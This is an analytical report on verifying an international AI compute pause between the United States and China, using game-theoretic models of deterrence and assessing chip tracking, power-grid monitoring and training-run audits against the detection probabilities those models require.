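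Each country either pauses or secretly advances, which gives it one of four payoffs:

| Outcome for the country | Symbol | Payoff in Gan's example |
|---|---|---|
| It advances secretly and the rival does not respond in time | T | 3.2 |
| Both countries pause | C | 2.5 |
| Both countries race | R | 1.0 |
| It pauses while the rival breaks out | S | 0.6 |

The payoffs are based on several assumptions. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and strategic control over the rival is worth another 4, which Gan calls Z. The countries share control equally if both pause or both develop AI, and a country that successfully breaks out gets all of it. A catastrophe, such as losing control of an AI system, would wipe out the value of both survival and control. Its probability is 10% if both countries pause, 20% if one develops AI and 40% if both do. Developing AI reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing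 reduces it by 0.2. A mutual pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and a successful breakout is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 to the country that breaks out.

If monitoring finds a secret advance in time, the other country restarts its own program and both end up in the race. So with detection probability p, a violator expects pR + (1 − p)T, while a country that complies gets C. Compliance is at least as good when

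p ≥ (T − C)/(T − R).

This is the basic formula d/(b + d) again. The violation gain d is T − C, or 0.7, and the penalty b is C − R, or 1.5. Their sum is T − R, or 2.2, so the required detection probability is 0.7/2.2, or about 32%.

The penalty is the loss of the agreement, so the UN Security Council doesn't have to impose it. The injured country only has to prefer racing to waiting, which it does in the example because R (1.0) is greater than S (0.6).

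### What monitoring costs

In Gan's model, findings arrive at random at an average rate of m per month. The chance of at least one finding within a response window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the leader, so w is 12, and a 32% chance of detection requires an m of about 0.032. At that rate, a continuing violation would go undetected for about 31 months on average.

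At the deterrence threshold, a breakout still succeeds 68% of the time, so the agreement relies on deterrence and offers little assurance if deterrence fails. Reducing the chance of success to 10% would take six times as much monitoring.

Both countries also have to accept the monitoring, and either can refuse and race instead. Monitoring at a rate of m findings a month lowers each country's payoff by 27m. Before that loss, cooperation is worth 1.5 more to each country than racing, so neither will accept a rate above 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings a month. At that rate, the probability of detection over 12 months is about 49%.

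An agreement is therefore possible at the start of the pause, because a 32% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating and the countries would accept up to 49%. The least monitoring that deters cheating reduces each country's payoff by 0.86 to 1.64, which is still more than the 1.0 it would get from racing. But Gan proves only that cooperation is then one equilibrium. Mutual racing is another, since a country that expects its rival to advance does better by advancing too.

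A country has no reason to sign an AI compute agreement if it would have to spend everything it gains from the agreement on checking it, so a detection rate can be technically achievable and still useless. Consent was not a constraint in the earlier examples, where an inspector paid for as much detection as it found worthwhile.

### Why the response window shrinks

During the pause neither country's AI improves, so the leader stays six months ahead, but both keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research, so a given program could work twice as fast after a year. A follower that starts cheating later in the pause therefore has more compute to close the same gap.

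At the start, the follower needs 12 months to close a six-month gap because 81% of its progress comes from copying the leader. Once the leader has stopped, the follower has less left to copy as it catches up, so it must close the rest of the gap with its own research, which speeds up as compute grows.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Findings per month needed to deter it | Value of the agreement after monitoring costs |
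|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The required detection probability stays at 32%, but monitoring has to become more intense to reach it in less and less time. At the highest rate the countries will pay for, reaching 32% takes 6.89 months. The catch-up time falls below this at month 18.9, and from then on each country would rather race than pay for the monitoring needed. At month 24, monitoring could still deter a breakout, but the agreement would be worth 0.70, less than the 1.0 from racing.

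The date depends heavily on the inputs. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would remain possible until at least month 31.8, but if it cost twice as much, there would be no agreement. A country that needs two months to restart its program after a finding can rely on the agreement only until month 10.9. If compute doubled every three months, the date would also be month 10.9.

When rivals are more evenly matched, there is less time to detect a breach. A follower six months behind the leader but with as much compute could catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, and neither country would pay for that much. This is a problem because governments may be more willing to sign an agreement when neither is far ahead.

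Gan suggests that the two countries could make the agreement last longer by requiring both to do the same safety research and verifying that they do. In a simulation, this cuts the risk of catastrophe during a three-year pause by about a third. Applying the same cut to the 10% risk in the game raises C to 2.6, which lowers the required detection probability to about 27% and keeps the agreement going until month 25.5.

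### How much weight the numbers can bear

The 32% and the 18.9 months are illustrative. Gan writes that no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and control, and the catastrophe risks and monitoring costs are also chosen inputs. The finding that growing compute shortens the window is more robust, because it holds whenever the follower's research speeds up with compute and the countries keep adding chips during the pause.

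The model also assumes that overtaking the paused leader is enough to win. In the underlying simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule after 36 months and still reaches the most advanced AI first, in month 39.6. A breakout is therefore worth 3.2 only if a temporary lead is valuable, perhaps because a country could use it to disable its rival's program. If all that matters is who reaches the most advanced AI first, T is too high for the follower, and so is the required detection probability.

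Other simplifications probably make cooperation look easier than it is. The game assumes that all findings are true and public, so there are no false alarms. The cost of monitoring includes only resources, although a government may worry more about letting a rival into its data centers. The leader's response window stays at 12 months, but if it also shrank as compute grew, the agreement could fail at month 12.4. In contrast, modeling only one round of decisions probably makes cooperation look harder, because countries that expect to renew an agreement many times have more to lose by cheating.

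Finally, each country knows the other's payoffs.

### A rival of unknown ambition

Gan leaves out unknown types, but the formula extends to them easily. Suppose that the baseline country has the payoffs in the example and does not know how much its rival values control. With everything else unchanged, the rival's violation gain is 0.35Z − 0.7 and its penalty is 0.15Z + 0.9, so its required detection probability is

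(0.35Z − 0.7)/(0.5Z + 0.2).

The detection probability needed to deter a breach is zero when Z is 2, because the gain from control only just covers the added risk and cost of advancing. It is 32% when Z is 4 and 50% when Z is 8. It never exceeds 70%, however ambitious the rival is, because the penalty also grows with ambition. The more a rival values control, the more it loses by dropping from certain control to half of it, in a race that has a 40% chance of ending in catastrophe.

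So uncertainty about ambition matters less here than in the earlier three-type example, where the penalty was the same for every type, but deterrence can still fail. The baseline country will pay for at most 49% detection at the start of the pause, which is enough to deter a rival that values control (Z) at up to about 7.5, but not one that values it at 8.

That rival, the more ambitious country, would be willing to pay for its own deterrence. Its gain of 2.1 from cooperation would cover its share of the cost of a 61% detection probability, and 50% is enough to deter it. The agreement fails because the less ambitious country's gain is 0.06 less than its share of the cost, so it refuses. The ambitious country could cover this shortfall from its surplus of 0.54 if the treaty let it pay more than half of the bill, but Gan's version has no such payments.

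A rival can also have too little ambition to deter cheating. A rival with a Z of 2 never cheats, but if it caught the other country cheating, it would get 0.4 from racing and 0.6 from doing nothing, so it would do nothing. The baseline country could then break out without fear of a response, and no amount of monitoring would deter it. With these risks and costs, a threat to restart is credible only if Z is above about 2.7.

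### A rival of unknown fear

The penalty for cheating is a race, which is bad in large part because it could end in catastrophe. A government that sees no risk of catastrophe in any outcome therefore has less to lose. Its penalty is only 0.6, the development cost that the pause would have saved, and the detection probability required to deter it is (0.5Z − 0.6)/(0.5Z). This is 70% when Z is 4 and 85% when Z is 8.

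The table changes all three of Gan's catastrophe probabilities in the same proportion, as the rival perceives them:

| Rival's value of control | Sees no risk | Half of Gan's risks | Gan's risks | Double Gan's risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 70% | 50% | 32% | 0% |
| 8 | 85% | 67% | 50% | 18% |
| 16 | 93% | 76% | 60% | 29% |

Either doubling the rival's ambition or halving its fear raises the required detection probability from the example's 32% to 50%. An intelligence agency therefore needs to know both whether the rival wants to dominate the world and whether its leaders think advanced AI might kill them.

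An ambitious and frightened government is a better treaty partner than a complacent one with moderate aims, because it will pay for more monitoring. Ambition makes cooperation more valuable, since a race puts half of a larger prize at risk, while lack of fear makes it less valuable. With a Z of 4 and no fear, a rival gains 0.6 from the agreement and will pay for only a 23% chance of detection, far below the 70% that would deter it. The cost of monitoring would have to fall by about 78% before this rival would pay for enough.

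Yet a side that fears catastrophe too much, like one with too little ambition, cannot credibly threaten to race. A rival that thinks the risks are double those in the example will not cheat when Z is 4, but it would also rather let the other side win than join a race with an 80% chance of catastrophe. Gan finds this effect using the risks from the simulation, which are more extreme than those in the game. In the simulation, a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe and a three-year pause has a 2.3% chance. At the start of the pause, the leader would not restart after catching a violation, so no monitoring can deter one. Its threat to restart becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race more survivable. The agreement then works until month 10.4.

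Lowering the risk of catastrophe does not restore the long agreement. In a version of the model where a race has a 28% chance of catastrophe, the threat to restart the race is credible from the first day, but cooperation is worth so little that the countries will pay for enough monitoring only until month 0.1. If monitoring cost half as much, they would pay for enough until month 5.3. For the agreement to last, both countries must fear a race enough to pay for monitoring, but not so much that neither would ever start one.

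### When doubt ends the agreement

Now suppose each country thinks the other is probably the type in Gan's example, but has a probability h of being a type that no affordable monitoring would deter, such as a rival with no fear of catastrophe.

Doubt makes the agreement less valuable, since with probability h the other side signs and then cheats. It also makes honest countries harder to deter. A country that complies while its rival secretly advances may end up with 0.6, whereas one that has been advancing too gets 1.0. Cheating becomes a form of insurance. At the start of the pause this has the following effects on a country of the ordinary type:

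| Chance that the rival is undeterred | Detection probability that keeps the country itself honest | Value of the agreement after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 32% | 1.64 |
| 10% | 33% | 1.42 |
| 20% | 35% | 1.19 |
| 30% | 37% | 0.94 |

Racing gives the country a payoff of 1.0, so it refuses the agreement once h is above about 28%. It refuses even if its rival is the ordinary type, with which it would have signed had it known. Paying for more monitoring to catch the undeterred type doesn't help either, because catching it raises the country's payoff only from 0.6 to 1.0, which is less than the extra monitoring costs.

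As the response window shrinks, the agreement can survive less doubt:

| Month of the pause | Highest detection probability the baseline country will pay for | Largest Z this deters | Largest chance of an undeterred rival that the agreement survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 7.5 | 28% |
| 6 | 43% | 5.9 | 21% |
| 12 | 38% | 4.9 | 12% |
| 18 | 33% | 4.1 | 2% |

With known payoffs, the agreement lasts almost 19 months. If each side thinks there is a 15% chance that the other is undeterred, the agreement fails within the first year. To deter all but the most dangerous 5% of possible rivals under the quantile rule, a country would have to put at least 95% of its prior on values of Z below 7.5 on the first day and below 4.9 a year later. It would also have to be confident that its rival shared its view of the risks.

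A rival's signature would not settle these doubts. When h is 20%, a rival with a Z of 4 and no fear expects a payoff of about 2.5 if it signs and cheats, 2.2 if it refuses and races, and 1.8 if it signs and complies, so it would sign and cheat. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine the same difficulty from the other side, asking how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They model the government's intentions as a type that the rivals cannot see. A promise separates the restrained type from the aggressive one only if the aggressive type would lose more by breaking it than it could gain. Few promises would meet that condition if the prize is dominance over every other country.

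### Other models of the race

Several other models from 2025 and 2026 describe when two countries would rather hold back than race. None of those below gives a required detection probability directly, but the formula (T − C)/(T − R) gives one if a violation that inspectors catch in time leads to an open race.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) concerns chips with built-in devices that could prove how their owners use them. Its appendix sets the value of cooperation at 1 and the value of losing the race, or of a catastrophe, at zero. The first country to cheat gets an average payoff of U × (1 − D) × P, where U is the value of winning, D is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and P is the cheater's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. Cooperation is stable if this payoff is less than 1. If U is 1.5 and D is 10%, P must be below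 74%.

If a cheat caught in time has an even chance of winning and an undetected cheat is certain to win, keeping P below 74% requires a detection probability of 52%. This result is very sensitive to U, as the paper warns. If U is 2, the required probability rises to 89%. If U is above about 2.2, even certain detection does not deter cheating, because an even race is then better than cooperation. If D is high enough, no detection is needed. The paper puts this threshold at 1/U, but its inequality implies 1 − 1/U, which is 33% when U is 1.5.

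*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries that each choose between careful and accelerated development. Accelerating alone raises a country's expected winnings by G, which is larger if the first to succeed gets much more than the second. It also imposes a shared cost c on everyone for the risk of disaster. If G is greater than c, both countries accelerate, although both would prefer that neither did. Otherwise, careful development is stable if each expects it of the other. The detection probability needed to deter acceleration works out as 1 − c/G. If G is 4, this is 25% for a rival that puts the shared cost at 3 and 75% for one that puts it at 1. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same perceptions and payoffs, and leave this kind of disagreement for later work.

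Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, compare a pause with a race that has a 15% risk of catastrophe and in which one country can start ahead. In one case, the winner gets everything and the better-placed country usually wins. If the rivals are equal and a catastrophe is exactly as bad as a safe victory is good, deterring cheating requires a 24% probability of detection. If one country has a 73% chance of winning a fair race, it complies without any monitoring, while the country that is behind needs a detection probability of 47%. The leader has little to gain by cheating, but for the country that is behind, cheating may be the only way to win. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion". It suggests that inspectors should worry more about the country that is behind.

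| Model | Required detection probability in the main case | If the rival sees no catastrophe risk | When no detection is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gan | 32% | 70% | The rival thinks the risks are twice as high |
| *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* | 52% | 67% | A race has at least a 33% chance of catastrophe |
| Roussel and colleagues, equal rivals | 24% | 72% | Catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as victory is good |
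| Abraham and colleagues | Depends on c and G | 100% | The shared cost is at least as large as the gain from accelerating |

The three figures near 70% are close partly by coincidence and partly because these models all give equal rivals in a race an even chance of winning a large prize, so the figures do not confirm each other. In all of these models, though, a rival that stops believing in the danger becomes much harder to deter.

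Some writers draw an optimistic conclusion from this. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, is so dangerous that verification "could be far from perfect" and still make cooperation possible. A LessWrong forum post, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, calculates how likely catastrophe must be before neither side wants to build such a system alone. A 10% chance is enough if catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, and 1% is enough if it is 99 times as bad. Above that probability, an agreement strictly speaking needs no enforcement, only enough verification for each side to be sure of the other. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study, also finds that accumulating risks could create conditions for cooperation.

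The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on both governments accepting the premise. Gan and the hardware paper treat a catastrophe as no worse than losing everything. Deterring a government would take less monitoring than their models imply if it thought extinction far worse than its own defeat, and more if it thought the danger exaggerated. Its rival would have to guess which view it held.

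### How the United States and China value a lead

Nobody seems to have measured Z for either country. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models it with a coefficient for how much each country dislikes its rival's progress, but the coefficient is an assumption.

The indirect evidence shows that both governments want to be ahead. Abraham and colleagues cite the White House's AI action plan of July 2025, which stresses national leadership, and the export controls and investment restrictions of successive American administrations. China has launched similar initiatives. Roussel and colleagues mention that shortly after a public statement in October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence, the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a plan to reach it, with more than $53 billion in investment.

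A government that spends heavily on AI without an agreement has shown that it would rather not lose the race, but this is weak evidence of its type, and so of what it would do under an agreement. With Gan's risks and costs, any country with a Z above 2.7 races if its rival does. A 15% chance of detection would deter some of these countries from breaching an agreement, but others would need a chance of nearly 70%.

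There is more evidence about fear, most of it from the West. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly take the risk of losing control of AI seriously. They point to the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which 28 countries, including the United States and China, raised concerns about catastrophic risks, and to the AI safety institutes that several governments then set up. In polls they cite, 61% of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity and 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. According to the LessWrong post, Xi Jinping also mentioned "loss of control" in a recent speech, but an outsider can hardly tell what to make of it.

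Polls measure the fears of voters, who will not decide whether to cheat. Official statements come from people who might make that decision, but a government that wants a lightly monitored agreement has a reason to sound frightened even if it is not. Spending on safety at the expense of speed would be better evidence, because a government that saw no danger would be reluctant to pay for it. But a government that expected to win everything by waiting could still find such spending worthwhile.

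The detection probability needed to deter a breach also depends on who is in charge, and that changes. A commenter on the LessWrong post pointed out that an aging leader might want superintelligence quickly in the hope of living much longer, which would raise the value of winning for that leader but not for the country. The post's author doubted that government officials think this way yet. Patell and Guest stress that a government's type can shift when new people take office, or when the same people find that dominance has come within reach. A five-year pause would span at least one American presidential election, so a prior about a rival's type formed at signing could be out of date well before the pause ended.

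## Can AI verification reach the detection probability required?

In models of a race between equal rivals, deterring cheating requires a detection probability of roughly 25% to 50% if the rival fears a catastrophe, and about 70% if it does not. Whether inspectors can reach those probabilities depends on what they have to find.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) divides verification into four subgoals. For computing that a country has declared, inspectors have to check that the country trained and ran the models it says it did, and that those models have the properties it reports. The other two subgoals concern undeclared computing, either in data centers that inspectors know about or in hidden ones, which include large stocks of chips spread over many sites. The paper considers only violations that need thousands of high-end chips for several months, because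 smaller ones are much harder to tell from measurement error.

They propose six layers of verification: security features built into chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer is meant to cover all four subgoals by itself.

### Why the weakest subgoal sets the whole

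A violator that wants to avoid detection will cheat where detection is least likely. Baker and colleagues therefore treat the overall detection probability as equal to that of the weakest subgoal. Suppose inspectors achieve the following:

| Way of cheating | Detection probability |
|---|---|
| False declaration | 90% |
| Secret use of a known data center | 80% |
| Hidden data center | 20% |

The baseline rival in Gan's model complies if the probability of detection is at least 32%. It would still build a hidden data center, where the risk of detection is only 20%, even though the three detection probabilities average 63%. Raising the other two to 99% would not change its decision.

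Several weak layers can together provide enough detection because a violator has to get past all of them, whereas one weak subgoal cancels out strong ones elsewhere. Suppose the 20% comes from three independent layers: intelligence agencies with a 10% chance of finding the hidden data center, whistleblowers with an 8% chance and interviews with a 3% chance. A fourth independent layer with a 16% chance would raise the total to about 33%.

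The layers may not be fully independent, though. Whistleblower programs and interviews both rely on someone in the project being disloyal or a bad liar, so a small, carefully chosen staff could defeat both.

The weakest-subgoal rule is only an approximation because, as Baker and colleagues point out, it ignores small violations of several kinds that add up. Suppose a violator needs 10,000 chips, and inspectors would detect a hidden data center of that size 60% of the time and the misuse of as many declared chips 80% of the time. If the violator gets half of its computing each way, the detection probabilities may fall to, say, 20% and 25%. The chance of detecting at least one of the two violations is then 40%, below the 60% that the rule gives.

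The rule can also understate detection. A hidden data center needs chips. If inspectors have a 15% chance of noticing that those chips are missing and an independent 20% chance of finding the building, their overall chance of detecting the cheating is 32%.

Finally, the rule assumes that every way of cheating is equally rewarding. When the rewards differ, each way of cheating has its own required detection probability, and the inspector has to reach all of them. In Gan's example, a cheater gains 0.7 from a breakout and loses 1.5 if caught. If a hidden data center were so small that it gained only 0.2, a detection probability of 12% would deter it. Misusing a large declared data center could still gain 0.7, so even a detection probability of 30% would not deter that.

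### How much compute could stay hidden?

Plan A is the US-China agreement set out in *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project calls a recommendation, not a prediction. The two countries would take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move them all to data centers that each side can audit. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the material, the AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in data centers too large to hide, and chip companies' sales records would lead to the rest.

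In a follow-up post to *Plan A*, the AI Futures Project says that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it still has "substantial uncertainty". According to the group's detailed analysis, quoted in a reader's comment on the post, China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation, if it began diverting chips a year before the agreement. The median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, a unit of computing power based on Nvidia's H100 chip.

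These figures are shares of the world's compute, but Astral Codex Ten seems to apply the 98.5% to China's compute alone. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about an eighth of the world's compute. If that were still true when the agreement began, hiding 1.4% of the world's compute would mean hiding about 11% of China's.

So far, public evidence supports a much lower figure than 98.5%. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI, a research group, traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million leading AI chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. Epoch AI also identified the buildings that house 15% of the chips, although it looked only for the largest data centers. The survey suggests that further work could trace many of the others, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Rodriguez and Cox, in their summary of Plan A, say that about 99% of AI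 compute sits in large data centers that countries could declare. Even if that is right, a government that planned to cheat would declare less than it could.

Smuggling adds to the doubt. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China in breach of US export controls by the end of 2025. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling. Trade records show only a small part of the smuggling. C4ADS (2026), an American research organisation, identified 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million in total.

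An inspector cannot be sure how many chips to look for. ChinaTalk puts China's compute at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. Inspectors who had located 1.8 million might have found all of it or less than 40%. The range spans 3 million H100-equivalents, twice the covert stock in Plan A's median estimate.

### Why 98.5% of chips is not a 98.5% chance of detection

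Suppose inspectors locate 98.5% of all chips. If they missed the others at random, a secret project with 1,000 chips would almost certainly include some they had found, so the detection probability would be close to 100%. If the missing 1.5% all belong to one project that inspectors have no means of finding, the detection probability is zero. A violator chooses which chips to hide, so the second case is closer to the problem inspectors face.

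Locating chips helps deter cheating mainly by reducing the violation gain, because a project with 1.5% of the chips can do less than one with half of them. The AI Futures Project estimates that an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI rapidly improves AI) would take six times as long with a tenth of the compute, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. If the same ratio held for a second tenfold cut, it would take 36 times as long with a hundredth of the compute, with a range of about 12 to 64. Astral Codex Ten reports that the group concluded a project with the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

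If this is right, the detection probability needed to deter a hidden project may be closer to the 12% in the earlier example than to 32%. But that depends on whether the agreement lets legal projects keep growing. Plan A does, and the AI Futures Project says the plan deliberately increases their compute because a covert project can copy new algorithms but not chips. Under a complete halt, only the covert project would advance, so the same hidden chips would be much more valuable.

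The gain from a hidden stock would also rise if AI came to need less compute. According to Astral Codex Ten, ordinary academic hardware may eventually be enough to train a dangerous system, and an agreement between countries that distrust each other would then become impossible. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one commenter asks what would keep an agreement stable after someone discovers an extremely efficient algorithm, since both governments could then run many superintelligent systems in secret.

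### Searching for small sites

The proposals differ on how small a violation inspectors have to find. In 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, published a draft international agreement. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, it prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requires monitoring from 10²². Three other proposals set the prohibition at 10²⁵ or 10²⁷. The MIRI draft also requires countries to register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips.

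A lower limit reduces what a country can gain without breaking the agreement, but it makes a breach harder to find. Satellites can usually pick out a data center with about 10,000 H100-equivalents by its cooling equipment. One classifier of satellite images detected every data center in its sample that drew more than 10 megawatts, but missed all four that drew less. A building with 100 chips looks like many other commercial buildings. These results are for data centers that nobody was trying to hide. If a country deliberately hides its data centers, inspectors cannot rule out sites with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, according to the survey.

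Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, studies much smaller sites. A 16-chip site uses about as much electricity as 20 American households, and does so day and night. On its own meter it would stand out, so the difficult case is a site on the premises of a much larger electricity user. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 places in the United States could conceal one. If inspectors visit some of them at random each year, and every visit to a hidden site exposes it, they need the following numbers to find at least one site of a covert network within two years, with a probability of 95%:

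| Operations in the training run | Hidden 16-chip sites needed | Inspections per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 13 | 24,112 |
| 10²⁶ | 131 | 2,649 |
| 10²⁷ | 1,313 | 267 |

Larger violations take fewer inspections to detect because the violator has to hide more sites and inspectors only have to find one. Random inspection is therefore least effective at enforcing the strictest proposal, MIRI's limit of 10²⁴. A run at that limit would need only two sites. By the same method, inspectors would have to visit more than three quarters of the 235,000 places to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

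Parshall also uses the deterrence formula, and notes that the target should be higher if an evader expects great benefits from a frontier model. A 95% target deters cheating even when the gain is up to 19 times the penalty, which is far more than is needed in the models of an AI race. For the 131-site network, a 32% chance of detection within 12 months would take about 700 visits in that year, a 70% chance about 2,150, and a 95% chance about 5,300. If each visit exposed a hidden site only half the time, the number of visits needed would roughly double in each case.

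American workplace safety inspectors make about 30,000 visits a year, roughly ten times as many as the IAEA. This suggests that a government could police its own companies this way, which is the case Parshall has in mind. The method assumes that inspectors can trust the electricity data. A government that is itself cheating can use its control of the grid to falsify that data, and it can put the chips on a military base that foreign inspectors may not enter. The required number of visits is then a poor guide to the chance of catching it.

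A covert network also needs people. Parshall estimates that 131 sites would keep one or two technicians busy full-time, besides the electricians and building staff who might notice something odd. Any of them could report the network through a whistleblower program, although a State with a security service could probably keep the secret more easily than a company.

### Auditing declared training

In a declared data center, inspectors know where the chips are and have to find out what the chips computed. Repeating all of the work would take about as much computing as the original, so inspectors have to check a sample.

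*REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) presents such an audit for a client who pays another company to fine-tune an AI model, or train an existing model further for a particular purpose. The company records every training step and seals the records cryptographically so that it cannot change them later. The auditor draws a random sample of steps only after the records are sealed, then repeats those steps from saved copies of the model and compares the results with the records.

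If there are 200 records and the auditor checks 10, the chance of picking a single altered record is 10/200, or 5%. By the deterrence formula, the penalty then has to be more than 0.95/0.05 = 19 times the gain. More alterations are easier to catch:

| Altered records out of 200 | Detection probability with 10 checks | Penalty needed, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 19 |
| 5 | 22.8% | 3.4 |
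| 10 | 40.9% | 1.4 |

The auditor can deter cheating with a smaller penalty by checking more records. If one of 200 records is altered, the auditor needs to check 64 to have a 32% chance of detecting it. If five are altered, checking 15 gives about the same chance of detecting at least one.

Checking the records that look suspicious can also help, but less reliably. Xia and colleagues ranked training steps by how unusual their reported results were. The most unusual group contained 9 of the 15 steps in which they had altered the learning rate, which governs how far each step adjusts the model, but only 1 of the 15 steps they had skipped. With enough checks to give at least a 90% chance of picking an altered step, this method cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two cases with altered learning rates. In a case where the skipped steps did not look unusual, it took 38% longer than random sampling.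 A violator that knows the ranking method has a reason to cheat in ways that look ordinary, so inspectors should still choose a large part of the sample at random.

False alarms may be rare in this kind of audit. In separate tests, Xia and colleagues repeated 2,100 training steps and got exactly the same numbers every time. Frontier training uses far more chips, and an exact match may be harder to achieve there.

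### What penalty could States impose?

In Gan's model the penalty, a return to racing, is only about twice the gain of 0.7. A penalty of 19 times the gain would be 13.3, which is more than a country can lose in this example. If detection led to its certain destruction, the country would lose the 2.5 that the pause was worth and the 0.8 it had spent on the breakout, a total of 3.3. Even with that threat, deterrence would require a detection probability of 17.5%.

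An audit with a 5% chance of detection is therefore hopeless if one altered record can deliver the whole gain. It looks much more promising if the violator has to alter many records. Suppose the gain of 0.7 is spread evenly over 200 steps, so each altered step gains 0.0035. The penalty needed to deter one alteration is then only about 0.07, and the same penalty deters larger violations because the chance of detection rises quickly with the number of altered steps. Inspectors need to know how concentrated the gain is to judge whether a small sample is enough.

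The threat to end the agreement is also less credible for small violations. The injured country would also lose 1.5 if the agreement ended, so it would probably overlook a breach that hardly hurt it. Smaller penalties seem more credible, such as a fine, a temporary loss of access to new chips, or heavier inspection of the data center involved. Plan A's joint control over the chip supply could make it fairly easy to cut off new chips, at least for a country that depends on foreign factories.

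Experience with export controls is discouraging. Grunewald and Fist (2025) report in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* that smuggling American technology to China has rarely led to criminal or civil penalties. Such penalties would fall on traders and companies, so a government deciding whether to break an AI agreement would care about them only if they stopped the chips from arriving.

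### Transparency that threatens security

Verification equipment may be fairly cheap. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the initial hardware for Plan A would cost single-digit billions and that verification would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data center. Governments may object more to what the inspectors would learn than to the cost.

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control monitoring has to make a state's weapons programs transparent enough to assure the other side that it is complying. But the same transparency can threaten the state's security, for instance by showing an enemy where to strike. If any monitoring that gives enough assurance also does too much harm to security, there will be no agreement, even if both sides would be better off with one. Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this in Iraq's weapons programs after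 the Gulf War, the arms competition between the great powers before the Second World War, and the Cold War.

Compute agreements have the same problem. A rival could use a complete list of data centers to choose targets, and an inspector who can see what a chip is computing may be able to steal the model. The forum post *total research transparency would be nice*, by an employee of the AI evaluation organisation METR, says that full openness about research would require the United States to give up much of its lead over China. The author expects a more limited system based on outside auditors. In Gan's model, a loss of security as large as the resource cost of monitoring would be enough to rule out an agreement.

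Supporters of privacy-preserving verification reply that inspectors can check a claim without seeing the information behind it. For example, both countries could build and guard a small computing cluster that they trust. A device in a data center would pass a sample of the work to this cluster, which would repeat it and report only whether the results matched, so the model and data would stay secret. Baker and colleagues think this could eventually work, and they outline ways to address every implementation problem they identified. They also say that a violator could probably get around the layers that depend on chips and attached devices until researchers make substantial progress. Astral Codex Ten gives one to two years for the monitoring technology in Plan A. Xia and colleagues' audit does not yet preserve privacy, since the auditor sees the model and the training data.

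This seems a good answer for declared data centers, where the secrets are in the computing. It helps much less with hidden ones, because to show that a military base contains no AI chips, a government has to let somebody look at the base, and cryptography cannot conceal what else is there. Privacy-preserving methods would therefore raise the probability of detection mainly at declared sites, where it is probably already highest. Finding hidden data centers, the weakest subgoal, would still depend on intelligence, informants and inspections that a State may refuse on security grounds.

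In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report, Harack (2025) outlines workable ways to verify some agreements but expects political and technical barriers to others, especially detailed rules for mobile devices such as weapons that use AI. Harack also argues that research now could reduce the cost of later agreements and the security concerns about them.

### Is there a numerical target?

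The United States and China have no agreement that limits AI compute, so there is no official detection target. Preparations for verification are at an early stage. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends that the US government use its existing AI dialogue with China to start preparing verification measures.

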